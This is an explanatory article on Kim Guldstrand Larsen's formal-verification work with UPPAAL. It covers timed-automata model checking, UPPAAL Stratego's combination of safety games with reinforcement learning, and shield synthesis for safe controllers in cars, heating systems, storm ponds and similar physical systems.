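# Kim Guldstrand Larsen on formally verified and shielded learning for safe controllers

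## Larsen's career and the UPPAAL verification tool

Kim Guldstrand Larsen is a computer scientist at Aalborg University in Denmark who works on formal verification, the use of mathematics and algorithms to prove that a system meets its requirements in every case. Much of his work concerns cyber-physical systems, meaning software that senses and controls something physical, such as a car, a heating system or a pump. Since the mid-2010s his group has combined verification with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The group wants controllers that learn to be efficient and are proven safe. It builds them in UPPAAL, a verification tool that is more than thirty years old.

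### From Edinburgh to Aalborg and Uppsala

Larsen received his first degree at Aalborg in 1982. According to his CV at Aalborg University, he then studied for a year under Dana Scott in Pittsburgh and for two years in Edinburgh under Robin Milner, a founder of the theory of concurrent processes (programs that run side by side and exchange messages). He received his PhD from Edinburgh in 1986 for a thesis on when two such processes count as equivalent in a given context. He became a full professor at Aalborg in 1993.

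Two pieces of theory from those years matter for the later work. In 1988, Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced modal transition systems, which appear in Academia Europaea's *Kim Guldstrand Larsen*. These specifications separate the steps a system must offer from those it may take, so one specification covers a range of acceptable behaviour. Probabilistic bisimulation, from a 1991 paper with his Aalborg colleague Arne Skou, defines when two systems that involve chance behave alike. From matching states, each must have the same probability of moving into any given class of matching states. Larsen's group later extended this yes-or-no test to a measure of distance between models.

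In 1995 Larsen was a visiting professor at Uppsala University in Sweden, and Uppsala and Aalborg universities released UPPAAL, whose name combines theirs. Earlier work in Uppsala by Wang Yi and others was a forerunner of the tool (*CAV Award 2013*, 2013). Larsen's main partners in Uppsala were Yi and Paul Pettersson, while Gerd Behrmann, Alexandre David and, later, Marius Mikučionis did much of the development at Aalborg. In 2013 CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification, gave its annual award to Larsen, Pettersson and Yi for UPPAAL (CAV, 2013). By then the tool had passed 100,000 downloads.

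### A machine with one clock

UPPAAL works on timed automata, a kind of model that Rajeev Alur and David Dill devised. A timed automaton is a state machine with real-valued clocks that all advance at the same speed. It has a finite set of locations, connected by edges. An edge may have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the machine to take the edge, and it may reset some clocks to zero. A location may have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the machine stays there, so the machine must leave before the condition fails. A state consists of the current location and the value of every clock. In each step, either time passes or the machine takes an edge.

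Behrmann, David and Larsen (2006), in *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The first automaton has one location, one clock x, and one edge from that location back to itself. The edge has the guard x ≥ 2, and the location has the invariant x ≤ 3. This automaton could represent a sensor that sends each signal two to three seconds after the previous one. A second automaton, the observer, stays in a location named idle between signals, passes through one named taken at the instant of each signal, and resets x as it returns to idle.

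The user then queries the model checker, the part of UPPAAL that decides whether the model has a given property. In a query, the prefix `A[]` means "in every reachable state" and `E<>` means "in some reachable state".

- `A[] Obs.taken imply (x>=2 and x<=3)` holds: every signal comes between two and three seconds after the last.
- `E<> Obs.idle and x>3` fails: the machine can never wait longer than three seconds.

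If the user deletes the invariant, the second query succeeds, since nothing now requires the machine to signal. Moving the upper limit from the invariant to the guard, as 2 ≤ x ≤ 3, is a subtler mistake because the model still looks like the original. The machine can now wait past three seconds, after which the guard can never hold again and the machine is stuck. The query `A[] not deadlock` detects this.

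### Why the answer covers every behaviour

A clock can take infinitely many values, so no program could check the states one at a time. UPPAAL instead groups them into symbolic states, each of which pairs a location with constraints on the clocks and represents all the clock values that satisfy them. The search keeps one list of symbolic states to explore and another of those it has finished. It takes a state from the first list and drops it if a finished state already contains it. Otherwise, it computes everything reachable from that state in one step and adds the results to the first list.

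For the sensor, the search starts with the observer idle and x at zero. Letting time pass gives the symbolic state "idle, 0 ≤ x ≤ 3". The edge can be taken when x is at least 2, which gives "taken, 2 ≤ x ≤ 3". The reset leads back to idle with x at zero, which the first symbolic state already contains, so the waiting list is empty and the search ends. These two symbolic states cover every run of the model, however long, and give both answers above. A simulator follows one run at a time, as Larsen, Pettersson and Yi (1997) point out in *UPPAAL in a nutshell*, so it may miss the faulty one however many it tries.

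When a safety property fails, UPPAAL can produce a run that breaks it. Larsen and his co-authors show this on a LEGO sorting machine in which a piston should push red boxes off a conveyor belt. In their first model, the controller waits 63 time units after sensing a red box before it fires the piston. UPPAAL found a run in which the controller senses the box at position 9 and fires when the box is at 72. The piston is back by 73, but the box is not within reach until 81. Increasing the wait to 72 time units puts every red box between positions 81 and 90 when the piston fires, which is exactly the stretch it covers, and the corrected model passed.

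The best-known early industrial case is a Philips audio protocol that CD players, amplifiers and other devices use to exchange control messages over a shared wire. The receiver decodes the bits from the timing of the signals, and each device's clock runs a little fast or slow, so the protocol has to tolerate some timing error. A 1994 hand proof for a simplified version with a single sender showed that the protocol fails once the error reaches 1/17, or about 5.9%. According to slides at Aalborg University, the first automated proof took seven hours in 1995 with the rival tool HyTech, while UPPAAL needed eight seconds.

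The full protocol, in which several senders can collide, was much harder to verify. In *Automated Verification of an Audio Control Protocol Using UPPAAL*, Bengtsson, Griffioen and colleagues (2002) report that their first attempt at a simple query did not finish in hours on a supercomputer. They then gave UPPAAL a way to mark sequences of steps that nothing may interrupt, so the search could skip many needless orderings, and the same query took seconds. They found that the protocol works with timing errors of up to 5% either way and fails at 6%. They also reconstructed a run that explained a known error in a version Philips had used in its products.

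The supercomputer episode illustrates a persistent obstacle to the method, "state-space explosion", in which the number of symbolic states can grow exponentially with the number of clocks and components. In 2000 Larsen and Franck Cassez studied an even harder case, models with stopwatches. These are clocks that can pause, and they are needed to describe a task that a computer interrupts and resumes. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a state is reachable in such a model, so UPPAAL computes a set that contains all the reachable states and possibly some unreachable ones. If this set contains no bad states, the system is safe, but a bad state in the set may be a false alarm. Cassez told Luca (2022), in *Interview with Franck Cassez and Kim G. Larsen*, that this matters little in practice because one can usually refine the model until the false alarms disappear.

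UPPAAL's proofs apply to the model of a system. If the model assumes that a sensor responds within three seconds and the real one can take four, the proof does not cover the real system. Users also have to trust UPPAAL itself. In *Developing Uppaal over 15 years*, Behrmann, David and colleagues acknowledge that they test its more than 200,000 lines of C++ but do not formally verify them: "research is not there yet".

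### Costs, tests and probabilities

Over the following years, the developers built other tools on the same techniques. UPPAAL CORA introduced optimisation. It searches for the lowest-cost run to a goal in priced timed automata, in which cost accumulates at a fixed rate in each location. UPPAAL TRON connects to a running device, derives inputs from a model and checks in real time whether the device's responses agree with the model. UPPAAL TIGA computes controllers, which the original tool could only check.

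UPPAAL SMC added probabilities to the models. In the sensor model, the signal comes at an unspecified time between two and three seconds. If every moment in that interval is equally likely, the probability of a signal before 2.5 seconds is one half. Larger models seldom allow such a calculation, so the tool estimates the probability. In statistical model checking, as Larsen (2017) describes it, the program generates a random run, checks whether the property holds on it, passes the result to a statistical algorithm and repeats until it has enough runs for the precision the user requested. The result is an interval with a confidence level, or a verdict on whether the probability exceeds some threshold. *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Larsen, 2022) uses the example of a farm where robots share narrow roads. UPPAAL estimated the probability of two robots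 reaching the field within 1,000 time units as between 0.71 and 0.81, with 95% confidence.

This avoids the explosion because the program never has to store the state space. However, the result is an estimate, and a poor one for rare events. A thousand runs without a failure show only, at 95% confidence, that the probability of failure is below about 0.3%. That might be acceptable for a heating system but would be alarming for brakes. Any errors in the model's probabilities also carry over to the estimate, so it depends on more assumptions than the proof does.

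### Choosing actions

Unlike the models described so far, a Markov decision process (MDP) includes decisions, and it is the usual model for a controller's situation. In each state the controller picks an action, and chance then determines the next state. Larsen's definition has a set of states S, which are lists of real numbers such as speeds and distances; a finite set of actions; a function that gives the probability density of the next state for each state and action; a cost for each step; and a set of goal states G. A strategy σ (called a "policy" in machine-learning papers) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The expected cost of reaching G from state s under σ is written E_σ(G, s), and the task is to find a strategy that minimizes it.

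Reinforcement learning looks for such a strategy by trying actions out, often in a simulator. In Q-learning, one of the methods UPPAAL uses, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After the n-th try, which cost c and led to state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − 1/n) · Q(s, a) + (1/n) · (c + min over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

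Suppose the estimate is 10 after four tries. The fifth try costs 2 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated cost of 3, for a total of 5. The new estimate is 4/5 of 10 plus 1/5 of 5, which is 9. After many runs, the program picks the action with the lowest estimate in each state. Since real-valued states never repeat exactly, UPPAAL groups them into regions and keeps estimates for each region.

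This procedure does not guarantee safety. A designer can attach a large cost to a crash, but the learner minimises the average cost. If a crash costs 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 trips, it adds only 0.1 to the expected cost per trip. A strategy that accepts this risk still has a lower expected cost if driving closer to the car in front saves 0.2 per trip. A finite amount of training also does not show that the strategy is the best one. In 2022 Larsen still listed the convergence of Q-learning, for models whose states the program has grouped in this way, as ongoing research. Running statistical model checking on the finished strategy would again give only an estimate.

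### LASSO

Larsen proposed combining model checking with machine learning in LASSO (Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems), for which the European Research Council awarded him an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros in 2015. In LASSO's *Highest Recognition for Danish Professor's Quest for Better IT*, he explained the idea using a car, whose brakes must work every time and on time, while compromises are acceptable for the radio. Model checking provides the hard guarantees but requires enormously complex models that are difficult to build. Machine learning gives the best results it can with the information available. His main partners were Radu Mardare and Manfred Jaeger at Aalborg and Axel Legay at the French research institute INRIA in Rennes.

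The project used learning for two purposes. One was to produce models where nobody had written any. *Learning, Analysis, SynthesiS and Optimization of Cyber-Physical Systems*, the European Union's CORDIS record of the project, lists a 2016 paper by Hua Mao, Jaeger, Larsen and others on learning probabilistic automata from data for model checking, and later work with Martin Tappler on learning MDPs. This reduces the modelling work Larsen complained of, but a proof about a learned model applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it.

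The other job was to find good strategies. According to CORDIS's report on the project's last period, the group combined symbolic methods with reinforcement learning in UPPAAL Stratego, another member of the family, and applied it to home automation, adaptive cruise control, traffic lights, drone fleets and small satellites. By 2022, Larsen had a new grant, S4OS, from the Danish Villum foundation, and he told Luca that he was spending "quite some time on marrying symbolic synthesis with reinforcement learning".

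## How UPPAAL Stratego combines safety synthesis with learning

UPPAAL Stratego, which David, Larsen and three colleagues presented in 2015, prevents the learner from accepting a few crashes in exchange for a lower average cost. It computes the safe actions in every state before learning starts, and the learner chooses only among those. Larsen (2019) describes the sequence in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*. The user models the system and its surroundings as a game with probabilities. Stratego first ignores the probabilities and solves the game for safety. It then restores them and uses reinforcement learning to find the safe actions with the lowest expected cost. The user can then evaluate the finished strategy with statistical model checking.

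### A game against the environment

A game in UPPAAL consists of timed automata whose edges are divided between two players, the controller and the environment, which stands for everything else. Each player decides when to take its own edges. A strategy is safe if no sequence of environment moves leads to a bad state. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *SOS* that this depends only on which moves have a probability above zero, not on how large the probability is. A safe cruise controller must therefore handle an emergency stop that happens once in a million trips as reliably as ordinary braking.

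This strictness helps because the probabilities in a model are often guesses. A wrong guess can make the learned strategy wasteful but not unsafe, as long as the model includes every move the real environment can make. But a controller that prepares for everything possible may have to be very cautious, and against a strong enough opponent, no safe strategy exists.

### Removing states until nothing changes

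The algorithm for a safety game starts from the set of all states that are not bad. Some of these are already hopeless, such as a car one metre from a wall at full speed. The algorithm removes every state from which no action surely keeps the system inside the set. Those removals can spoil other states, whose only good action led to a state that has just gone, so the algorithm goes through the set again. It stops when a round removes nothing:

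W₀ = all states that are not bad

Wₙ₊₁ = the states in Wₙ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wₙ

The final set W is a fixed point, meaning that another round would return the same set. The rounds must end if there are finitely many states. Every state in W has an action that guarantees the system stays in W. From any state outside W, the environment can force the system into a bad state.

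The most permissive safety strategy allows, in each state of W, every action whose possible next states all lie in W. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the classical result that this strategy is unique, needs no memory of earlier states, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. If the starting state is not in W, no controller can guarantee safety in that model.

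UPPAAL TIGA solves such games for timed systems, using symbolic states like those of the model checker, and Stratego uses it for the safety step. The learner then picks only from the actions this step allows, so a badly trained strategy may perform poorly but is still guaranteed to be safe in the model.

The strategy needs to be permissive to give the learner a choice of actions. A rule that a car must always brake might also be safe, but it would allow only one action.

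Learning tends to find strategies that do well on average, but it gives no comparable guarantee. Statistical model checking then estimates how well the strategies do. In the farm example from Larsen's 2022 slides, robots that chose at random among the safe actions earned an average reward of 339 ± 8 over 300 simulated runs. With the learned strategy they earned 969 ± 14, though nobody has proved that this is close to the maximum.

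### Cruise control, with one state by hand

In 2015 Larsen, Mikučionis and Jakob Haahr Taankvist applied the method to adaptive cruise control. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* documents the model. The controller drives a car named Ego, and the environment drives Front, the car ahead. Once a second each car chooses to accelerate, maintain its speed or brake, and a car that keeps braking eventually reverses. Ego chooses first, without knowing what Front will do. The distance between them must stay above 5 "no matter what Front is doing", as Larsen (2017) put it in a talk.

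Three queries show the steps:

- `A[] distance > 5` fails when nothing restricts Ego. If Ego chooses at random, statistical model checking puts the probability of a crash within 100 seconds at 85 to 86%.
- `strategy safe = control: A[] distance > 5` solves the safety game and stores the most permissive strategy under the name safe.
- `strategy safeFast = minE(D) [<=100]: <> time >= 100 under safe` starts the learning. D is the distance added up over the 100 seconds, so a low D means that Ego follows closely. The words "under safe" limit the learner to the safe actions.

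In one state that can be checked by hand, both cars are driving at 10 m/s, 30 metres apart. Speeds range from −10 m/s (reversing) to 20 m/s, and braking or accelerating changes a car's speed by 2 m/s each second. The worst Front can do is brake until it is reversing at full speed, and Ego's best reply is also to brake. An action is therefore safe if Ego can take it for one second, brake from then on, and still stay more than 5 metres from Front.

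- **Brake.** Both cars slow down together and stay 30 metres apart. This is safe.
- **Keep speed.** After one second Ego is at 10, Front is at 8 and the distance is 29. Both cars now brake, and Ego gets 2 metres closer each second for nine seconds, until Front reaches its limit. Ego needs one more second to match Front's speed and gets 1 metre closer in that time. The distance is then 10, so this is safe as well.
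- **Accelerate.** After one second Ego is at 12, Front is at 8 and the distance is 28. Ego now gets 4 metres closer each second even though it is braking, and six seconds later the distance is 4. This is unsafe.

In this state, the safe strategy allows braking and keeping speed, but not accelerating. Accelerating can lead to a state that the algorithm removes from the set in its sixth round, because Front can force a crash from there in six steps. The original state stays in the set. If the cars had been 50 metres apart, all three actions would have been safe.

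A car that chooses at random among its safe actions never crashes in the model, but it does not stay close to the car ahead. Aalborg University reports an average distance of 138 under this safe strategy and 24 under the learned one. The car also learned to match the speed of the car ahead. The difference between their speeds ranged from −22 to 30 before learning and from −4 to 4 afterwards.

The 2015 proof was incomplete because it covered the distance only at whole seconds. If Ego is approaching Front at 2 metres per second when Ego brakes and Front accelerates, then with the accelerations used above, the distance is the same after one second but half a metre shorter halfway through. In later work, Larsen, Taankvist and others added a method that bounds the movement between decisions. Ashok and colleagues used this stronger version, which increased the stored strategy from 1.8 million entries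 to 5.9 million.

### Splitting states where the costs differ

The learner groups real-valued states into regions. Regions that are too large mix states that need different actions, while regions that are too small each get too few training runs for a reliable estimate.

Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, illustrate the problem with a single clock x that runs from 0 to 10. The aim is to get x above 9. In each turn the controller either resets x to zero at no cost or keeps its value at a cost of 15. Time then passes until x reaches a random point between its current value and 10, at a cost of 2 per time unit. The average cost is 81.7 when the controller chooses at random, 51.9 when it resets whenever x is at most 7, and 48.2 under the best strategy, which resets whenever x is at most 4.8. The decision depends only on which side of 4.8 x falls, so dividing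 the range at other points just leaves less data for each part.

Their program looks for such borders while it learns. It starts with one region for each action, covering all states. In each region it keeps one provisional cut for every dimension, for example one at a certain speed and one at a certain distance. It records the number, mean and variance of the cost estimates on each side of a cut. After each new sample, it compares the two sides using two statistical measures, one based on their means and the other on the whole shape of their distributions. The program keeps a running score of how often the sides have differed and makes the cut permanent when the score passes a threshold, so one odd result is not enough for a split. Each half then starts with its own mean as its cost estimate.

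The paper applies this to Q-learning and M-learning, which first estimates the probabilities and costs of moving between regions and then calculates the expected costs from these estimates.

Jaeger and colleagues compared M-learning and Q-learning with Stratego's earlier learning method, training each 50 times and testing each result on 1,000 runs. On a floor-heating model with five rooms, the median cost after 10,000 training runs was 267 for M-learning, 278 for Q-learning and 310 for the older method. After only 100 training runs, the older method had the lowest median cost, at 367 against 419 and 568. It also did best in one of the highway scenarios, where its median cost after 10,000 runs was 6, against 8 for Q-learning and 14 for M-learning.

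In the highway scenario, the cost was the time left in the run after a crash. The program had not solved a safety game first, so only this cost discouraged collisions. All three methods had an average cost above zero, which means that some test runs with each method still ended in a crash.

For tasks of limited length whose probabilities and costs vary continuously, the authors prove that upper and lower bounds on the best achievable cost converge as splitting makes the regions smaller. They leave open whether this also holds when the program chooses the regions from data.

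### Heating a house fifteen minutes at a time

The group used floor heating in an eleven-room family house to test a problem too large to learn all at once. Each room has a hot-water loop that a valve opens or closes. The existing "bang-bang" controller checks the temperatures every 15 minutes and opens the valve of every room below its target. It ignores the weather, the heat that passes between rooms and the limited pressure in the pipes.

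Eleven valves have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible settings, so there are more than four million combinations over two periods. When the group gave Stratego the whole problem, it learned sensible settings for about two periods and then left the heating off.

The group made the problem smaller in two ways. The first was to learn online, while the system runs. *Optimal Controller Synthesis with Application to Floor Heating* (Lux and Srba, 2018) presents a 15-minute control cycle in which the controller reads the temperatures and the forecast, applies the setting it has already computed, and spends the remaining time learning the next one. The controller looks only 45 minutes ahead.

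The second was to learn compositionally, one part of the house at a time. The learner optimises five valves while a simple rule operates the other six, then optimises those six while the first five follow their new strategy. It can repeat this several times. Each step involves 32 or 64 settings instead of 2,048, but the combined strategy may not be the best for the whole house.

In *Toolchain for User-Centered Intelligent Floor Heating Control*, Agesen, Larsen and colleagues compared this controller with the bang-bang one over three days of weather from each of five cities. They measured discomfort as the squared difference between actual and target temperature, weighted by the room's importance and summed over time. With weather from Aalborg, discomfort fell from 14,583 to 8,342 and energy use from 14,180 to 12,626. Across the five cities, discomfort fell by 38 to 52% and energy use by 2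 to 12%.

The percentages can be misleading. With weather from Anadyr, in the far east of Russia, discomfort fell by 38% but was still about a hundred times the level under the old controller in Aalborg.

These tests used a simulated house, which the group connected to a real gateway, relay box and valve from the manufacturer, Seluxit. The learning method penalized cold rooms but set no lower limit on the temperature, so there was no safety proof.

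The group later moved on to larger buildings. In *Towards Model-Driven Heat Pump Control in a Multi-Story Building*, Hasrat, Andersen and colleagues fitted a thermal model to a year of sensor data from six occupied apartments that share a heat pump and a hot-water tank. Here too, they used Stratego to learn a controller for cost and comfort, without a safety game. The controller takes electricity prices into account as well as the weather, and they report energy costs 43% lower than with the building's existing control, at the same level of comfort.

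Larsen also describes traffic control as a successful use of online learning. He cites a 2019 study of intersections with traffic lights, but gives no figures, road tests or safety proof. He adds that online learning may be too slow for a cruise controller, which must respond within milliseconds.

### Keeping a pond from overflowing

Storm-water ponds collect rain from roads and roofs and release it slowly into a stream. An overflow can flood the land downstream, so the pond should have spare room before heavy rain. But dirt settles better when the pond is full, so the safety requirement conflicts with the goal of settling as much dirt as possible.

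Goorden, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds*, modelled a pond south of Aarhus whose water can rise 300 cm above its permanent level. Its fixed outlet releases 95 litres per second. They replaced this with a valve that can switch once an hour between three settings (0.25, 1 and 1.5 times that flow). They used rainfall records from three days in September 2019 and added 10% uncertainty to the rain's timing and intensity.

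When the water started at 100 cm, the pond with the fixed outlet overflowed in one of ten simulated runs, and the expected overflow time was 1.8 minutes. The learned strategy kept the water lower and avoided overflow, but the measure of how poorly dirt settles rose by 22%. When the water started at the permanent level, which left more spare capacity, the learned strategy lowered that measure by 18%. The tool found no strategy that met the requirement from 150 cm. The authors suggest that such a result could serve as a flood warning.

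The paper describes these strategies as safe, but a footnote shows that Goorden and colleagues did not run the safety step separately. They put the no-overflow condition into the learning query, as part of the goal that a run has to reach. The learner then worked from at most 100 simulated runs at a time. The safety claim therefore rests on simulation, which is weaker evidence than the cruise-control proof. The warning at 150 cm is also weaker, because the learner's failure to find a safe strategy does not prove that none exists. The group did not test the controller on the real pond and lists validation with real data as future work.

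### Strategies small enough to use

The cruise-control strategy has nearly six million entries, far too many for a small processor in a car. Ashok and colleagues turned it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on speed and distance, with 2,713 nodes. Ordinary tree-learning programs choose actions based on the majority of examples at the end of a branch, which could allow an action in states where it is unsafe. Their version allows an action only if the strategy permits it in every state on that branch. The tree is therefore as safe as the original strategy, and their program can export it as simple code. They could also shrink the tree to 1,249 nodes without losing safety, but the accumulated distance to the car ahead then rose from 2,627 to 4,210.

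*CommonUppRoad* (2024) makes these functions part of a broader set of tools by connecting UPPAAL to CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing self-driving software. It translates the scenarios into UPPAAL models automatically and returns the strategies as decision trees or as paths for the car to follow. Users can synthesise a controller by exhaustive search or by learning, and check it exhaustively or statistically. A shield is a component that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions, and *CommonUppRoad* compares the permissive strategy to a shield that doesn't require anyone to list those actions by hand.

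## How shields are computed for systems too complex to solve exactly

The word "shield" comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposes protecting circuits that are too complex to verify by attaching a small component to their output, which lets correct outputs through and changes incorrect ones as little as possible. One example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may use many sensors and elaborate optimisation, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green cannot pass from one road to the other without a red phase for both. Bloem's group computes the shield by solving a safety game, as Stratego does. Larsen and others had already limited a learner to safe actions for timed systems in 2014, but they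 did not call this a shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied shields to reinforcement learning. One of its tests is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before the controller can close it, so the shield blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres. The shielded learner reached its best strategy sooner than the unshielded one. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the main drawback is that someone has to supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. Some newer methods, such as the one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learn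 a model.

### Keeping a ball in the air

The water-tank game has only 602 states. Most physical systems are much harder, because setting up the game requires working out which states can follow each action. For general hybrid systems, no algorithm can do this in every case. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues in Larsen's group used simulations instead of computing the exact answer in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023).

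Their main example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The ball's state is its height and velocity. At each bounce it keeps a random 85 to 97% of its speed. Every 0.1 seconds the player either hits the ball downwards or does nothing. A hit carries a penalty of 1 and works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball is dead once it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less.

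The player has to plan ahead. If a ball falls from rest at 5 metres and the player does not hit it, a bad bounce returns it to only 3.6 metres (0.85² × 5). It then stays out of reach, since every further bounce is lower. Ordinary reinforcement learning found a strategy that needs about 48 hits in two minutes, but it was not safe, despite a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball.

The method of Brorholt and colleagues has five steps:

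1. Divide the state space into a grid of cells, each covering a small range of heights and velocities.
2. Pick n evenly spaced values in each dimension of a cell, which gives n² starting points for the ball. From each point, simulate 0.1 seconds for each action.
3. Draw an arrow from the starting cell to every cell where a simulation ends.
4. Solve the safety game on this finite graph, with cells in place of states.
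5. Use the game's most permissive safety strategy as the shield.

Step 2 must also account for random effects. The program can sample the random factor as one more dimension, or it can use the worst value, which for the ball is the bounce that loses the most speed.

An exact graph would have an arrow from cell C to cell C′ under an action whenever at least one state in C can lead to at least one state in C′. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a safe strategy for this graph is also safe for the original model if the controller looks up the cell containing the current state and takes an action allowed there. This is because every step of the model follows some arrow, and the strategy is safe whichever arrow is followed.

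Sampling loses this guarantee. A simulation that ends in a cell proves that the arrow to it exists, but a state between two sample points may lead to a cell that no simulation reached. If that cell is unsafe, the shield may allow an action it should block. Extra arrows only make the shield more restrictive. JuliaReach, a tool for computing reachable states, may add extra arrows but does not miss real ones, as with UPPAAL's treatment of stopwatches, so a shield built with it is safe by construction.

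### What the sampled shields achieved

The group tested each sampled shield with an agent that picked at random among the allowed actions for a million episodes. A trained agent might have avoided danger by itself and never challenged the shield.

| Cell width | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
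| 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The ball is a fairly easy case for JuliaReach because its equations of motion are linear.

For the 19-minute shield, the group reports a 99% confidence interval of 99.9999% to 100% for the probability that an episode is safe. A million episodes without a failure would normally support a lower limit of 99.9995%, which the group reports for its other models. With that limit, up to one in 200,000 two-minute episodes could still fail, or about one every nine months of continuous play.

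A shield can also pass its tests even though the sampling missed some arrows. Another model in the paper is an industrial circuit that raises 10 volts to 15 and must stay within half a volt of its target. With cells 0.05 wide and two points per dimension, the method produced a shield that never failed in testing. With three or four points and the same cells, it classified the starting state as unsafe, so the first shield existed only because the sampling had missed some arrows. Narrower cells gave a shield at every setting, so the circuit may well be controllable.

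### Shielding during or after learning

A pre-shield is active while the agent learns, as in Stratego. A post-shield is added after training and replaces the agent's unsafe choices. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two on cruise control, where the cost again rises with the distance to the car ahead. The pre-shielded agent's cost was 6,912, 39% lower than the post-shielded agent's 11,371.

The pre-shielded agent looks for the best strategy under the shield's restrictions. The post-shielded agent learns without the shield, so it may come to rely on actions that the shield later blocks, such as following the car ahead too closely, and its strategy is not designed for the situations that follow a correction. When the post-shield intervened, it chose at random among the safe actions. The group also tried training it to choose the lowest-cost safe action, but this reduced the cost by only 5%,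 not enough to make up for learning without the shield, and increased the number of interventions by 29%.

The group also trained agents without a shield, using penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for unsafe behaviour. Higher penalties made the agents safer but never guaranteed safety. The agents with low penalties had the lowest costs of all, because they took risks that a shield would block.

An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) trained agents to drive a line of cars close together in *It's Time to Play Safe*, a joint paper from Graz and Aalborg. Agents that trained without a shield and received one afterwards earned more reward than agents shielded throughout, scoring 915 against 603 with two cars and 608 against 342 with ten. However, the 2020 shield corrected unsafe actions after the agent chose them, even during training, while the 2023 pre-shield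 offered only safe actions from the start. The learning programs also differed. Bloem and colleagues say the effect needs more experiments, so the 39% may not hold for other learners.

### Choosing better coordinates

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million. Each cell also needs more simulations. With three sample points per dimension, a cell needs nine simulations per action in two dimensions and 81 in four.

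Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, reduce the number of intervals each dimension needs by changing the coordinates. A rectangular grid suits few physical systems, because their states rarely move parallel to its axes. For example, an object that circles an obstacle at a constant distance never hits it, but on a coarse grid of horizontal and vertical positions, a cell near the obstacle contains some state whose path leads into an unsafe cell. The algorithm therefore removes that cell too, which makes other cells unsafe in turn, until no safe cells are left. With angle and distance from the centre as coordinates, the object stays in one row of cells, which prevents this chain of removals.

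The program finds the graph's arrows by converting each state back to the original coordinates, simulating a step there and converting the result to the new coordinates. The group proves that a safe strategy for the new grid is also safe in the original coordinates. This proof also assumes an exact graph, but the experiments used sampling.

For the ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air (9.81 × height + ½ × velocity² for a mass of 1 kg). This reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and the program computed the shield in 1.3 seconds. They compare this with the 19 minutes it took in 2023, but that was for a grid of 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells had taken about two minutes, so the speedup is probably closer to a hundredfold than to the thousandfold they report.

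On a model of a satellite that must avoid several obstacles, using angle and distance as coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computing time from 161 seconds to 10. The third test was a pole balanced on a moving cart, for which the group knew of no useful constant quantity. They computed a rough shield that covered only three steps ahead, fitted a curve midway between its borders, and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. This reduced the grid from 900 cells to 400.

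The new coordinates did not make the learned controllers worse. On the satellite model, the agent collected an average reward of 1.50 under the new shield, compared with 0.79 under the old one. But someone has to find a suitable transformation for each system, and in all three tests the number of dimensions stayed at two. The method reduces the computation needed for each dimension, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

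### One shield for each agent

Systems with many agents have far more variables. A line of ten cars has 19, made up of ten speeds and nine gaps. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) gives each car its own shield, based on only three variables: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Adding cars to the line therefore doesn't make each shield larger.

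Each car must keep a gap of more than 0 and less than 200 metres to the car ahead. Without further assumptions, no shield can guarantee this for most of the cars, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it, and in the model a damaged car comes to a standstill and may then collide with the car ahead. The shields for these cars are therefore computed on the assumption that the car behind will not hit them, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The proof must not be circular, with two cars each relying on the other's guarantee. It can run from the back of the line to the front because the rearmost controlled car has no car behind it and needs no assumption. The cars do not need to communicate on the road.

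For three cars, the group stopped computing a single joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% done. When they reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars with the 200-metre maximum gap, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and used it for all nine controlled cars.

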